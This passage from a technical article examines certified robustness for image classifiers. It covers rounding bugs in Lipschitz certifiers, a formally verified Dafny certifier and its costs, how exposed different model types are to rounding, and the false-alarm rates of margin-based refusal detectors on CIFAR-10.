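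The code also certified any input with equal scores for all classes, at every radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. This happened because removing the winning class from the list of rivals also removed every class tied with it. When weights were near 10⁻³⁸, close to the lower limit of 32-bit numbers, rounding turned the Lipschitz constant into zero, so the code certified everything.

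### What a formally verified certifier costs

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about programs. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original input receives a different class. The program uses Gram iteration, takes upper bounds for square roots and stores numbers as exact fractions. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error.

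Exact fractions make the program slow. On a laptop, computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, 20 minutes for Fashion-MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. The program does this only once per network, and then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each output. Certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the figure from the unverified code.

The restriction to simple networks reduces accuracy more. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its CIFAR-10 network has 36.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about half the 73.2% that LipNeXt reaches without extra training images.

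The proof also assumes several standard facts about matrices and assumes that the network computes with exact numbers. A deployed network rounds its scores, so the proof does not cover rounding errors in the forward pass, which Tobler and colleagues leave to future work.

### How exposed each kind of model is

The attacks above targeted linear models and ordinary neural networks. The following comparison of other models is inferred from how they compute their outputs, not measured.

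An ℓ∞-distance network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, so the constant doesn't need to be estimated. Taking a maximum causes no rounding, so rounding errors come only from subtracting the stored vectors and adding the biases, and later layers do not magnify them. In a six-layer network with intermediate values below 16, 32-bit rounding should change each score by less than 0.00001. Subtracting 0.00002 from each radius would cover the errors at both the original and the altered input, a negligible loss at a radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. SortNet also rounds when it computes weighted sums, but each sum has only ten terms.

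Euclidean prototype classifiers with an exact radius resemble the linear models that Jin and colleagues attacked. The hypothesis margin is usually well below the true distance to the boundary, so a certificate based on it can tolerate more error.

A tree ensemble rounds only when it adds up the leaf outputs, because comparing a stored number with a threshold is exact. This rounding matters only if the total is extremely close to zero. However, converting a feature to a lower precision before the comparison could move it across a threshold.

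A monotone detector's score stays monotone despite rounding if the detector always adds its terms in the same order, because correct rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The greater risk is feature extraction in which adding content can lower a feature.

In a convex network, rounding can make an inactive ReLU appear active and so change the gradient. Because the hidden weights are non-negative, the plane with this gradient still lies below the function, and at the input it is only slightly below the score. The program then divides by the gradient's norm to get the radius. For ℓ∞ attacks on a CIFAR-10 image, this norm is a sum of at least 3,072 rounded numbers. If rounding makes the sum too small, the radius is slightly too large.

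Estimation error probably matters most for deep networks whose certificates multiply many layer constants. If power iteration underestimates each of ten constants by 1%, their product is 9.6% too small and the certified radius is 10.6% too large.

Layers with a nominal constant of 1 can have a similar problem. Brau and colleagues describe designs that approximate orthogonal weights with a truncated series or a few steps of an iteration. If 50 such layers each had a true constant of 1.001, the network's constant could be as high as about 1.05. Brau and colleagues also point out that LipNeXt uses reduced precision when it maintains its orthogonal matrices, so its constant depends on the arithmetic used in both training and certification.

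### Refusing inputs with small margins

A system can also use a certified radius to help decide whether to answer. The SortNet detector from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues refuses any input whose radius is too small to rule out an attack. Their October 2026 tests used CIFAR-10 images and ℓ2 attacks of size at most ε. The certified detector refuses an input whose margin is below √2 × L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. They compared it with a rule that refuses an input if SortNet's own certified ℓ2 radius is below ε. Both caught 100% of the attacks that changed a prediction. The table shows each rule's false alarm rate, the share of unaltered images it refused.

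| ε | Certified detector | SortNet's own radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100% |

The difference between the columns is puzzling. The certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, so the two rules should refuse the same images if they use the same constants.

One possible cause of the discrepancy is the choice of norm. SortNet's Lipschitz constant of 1 is for ℓ∞. From that constant alone, an ℓ2 change of size ε could move two scores by ε each, so the detector would have to refuse inputs with margins below 2ε to guarantee that it catches every attack. If it used L = 1, its threshold of √2 × ε would be too low for that guarantee, even though it missed no attacks in the test. This explanation is inferred from the published definitions and would probably account for only part of the discrepancy. Until someone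 resolves it, the higher false-alarm rates are the safer guide.

Even on the lower figures, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the false-alarm rate, from about one image in ten to nearly one in three. This kind of rule refuses any image that has no certificate at ε, so its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images without one, whether their predictions are right or wrong. Under the same rule, the verified CIFAR-10 network from Tobler and colleagues would refuse 54% of unaltered images at a radius of 0.141, and 22% of its remaining answers would be wrong. A content-moderation service could send refused images to human reviewers, but so many refusals would be unacceptable in many other systems.

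Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried estimating L separately for each input, from how quickly its margin falls under a simulated attack. At ε = 0.3, the simpler of their two versions refused 21.3% of unaltered images and caught every attack in the test. But only 59.0% of those attacks met the condition for a formal guarantee, because the local estimate can be too small. Checking that condition requires the original input, which an operator does not have when an altered one arrives.

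An attacker may also want to force refusals. An image with a certified radius of 0.15 passes when ε is 0.1, but a change of size 0.06 could reduce its radius to 0.09 and make the system refuse it. The detection rates do not measure this, because they count only attacks that change the prediction. An image is guaranteed an answer under every allowed change only if its certified radius is above 2ε. SortNet certified none of the unaltered test images at a radius of 1.0, so at ε = 0.5 none of them has that guarantee.
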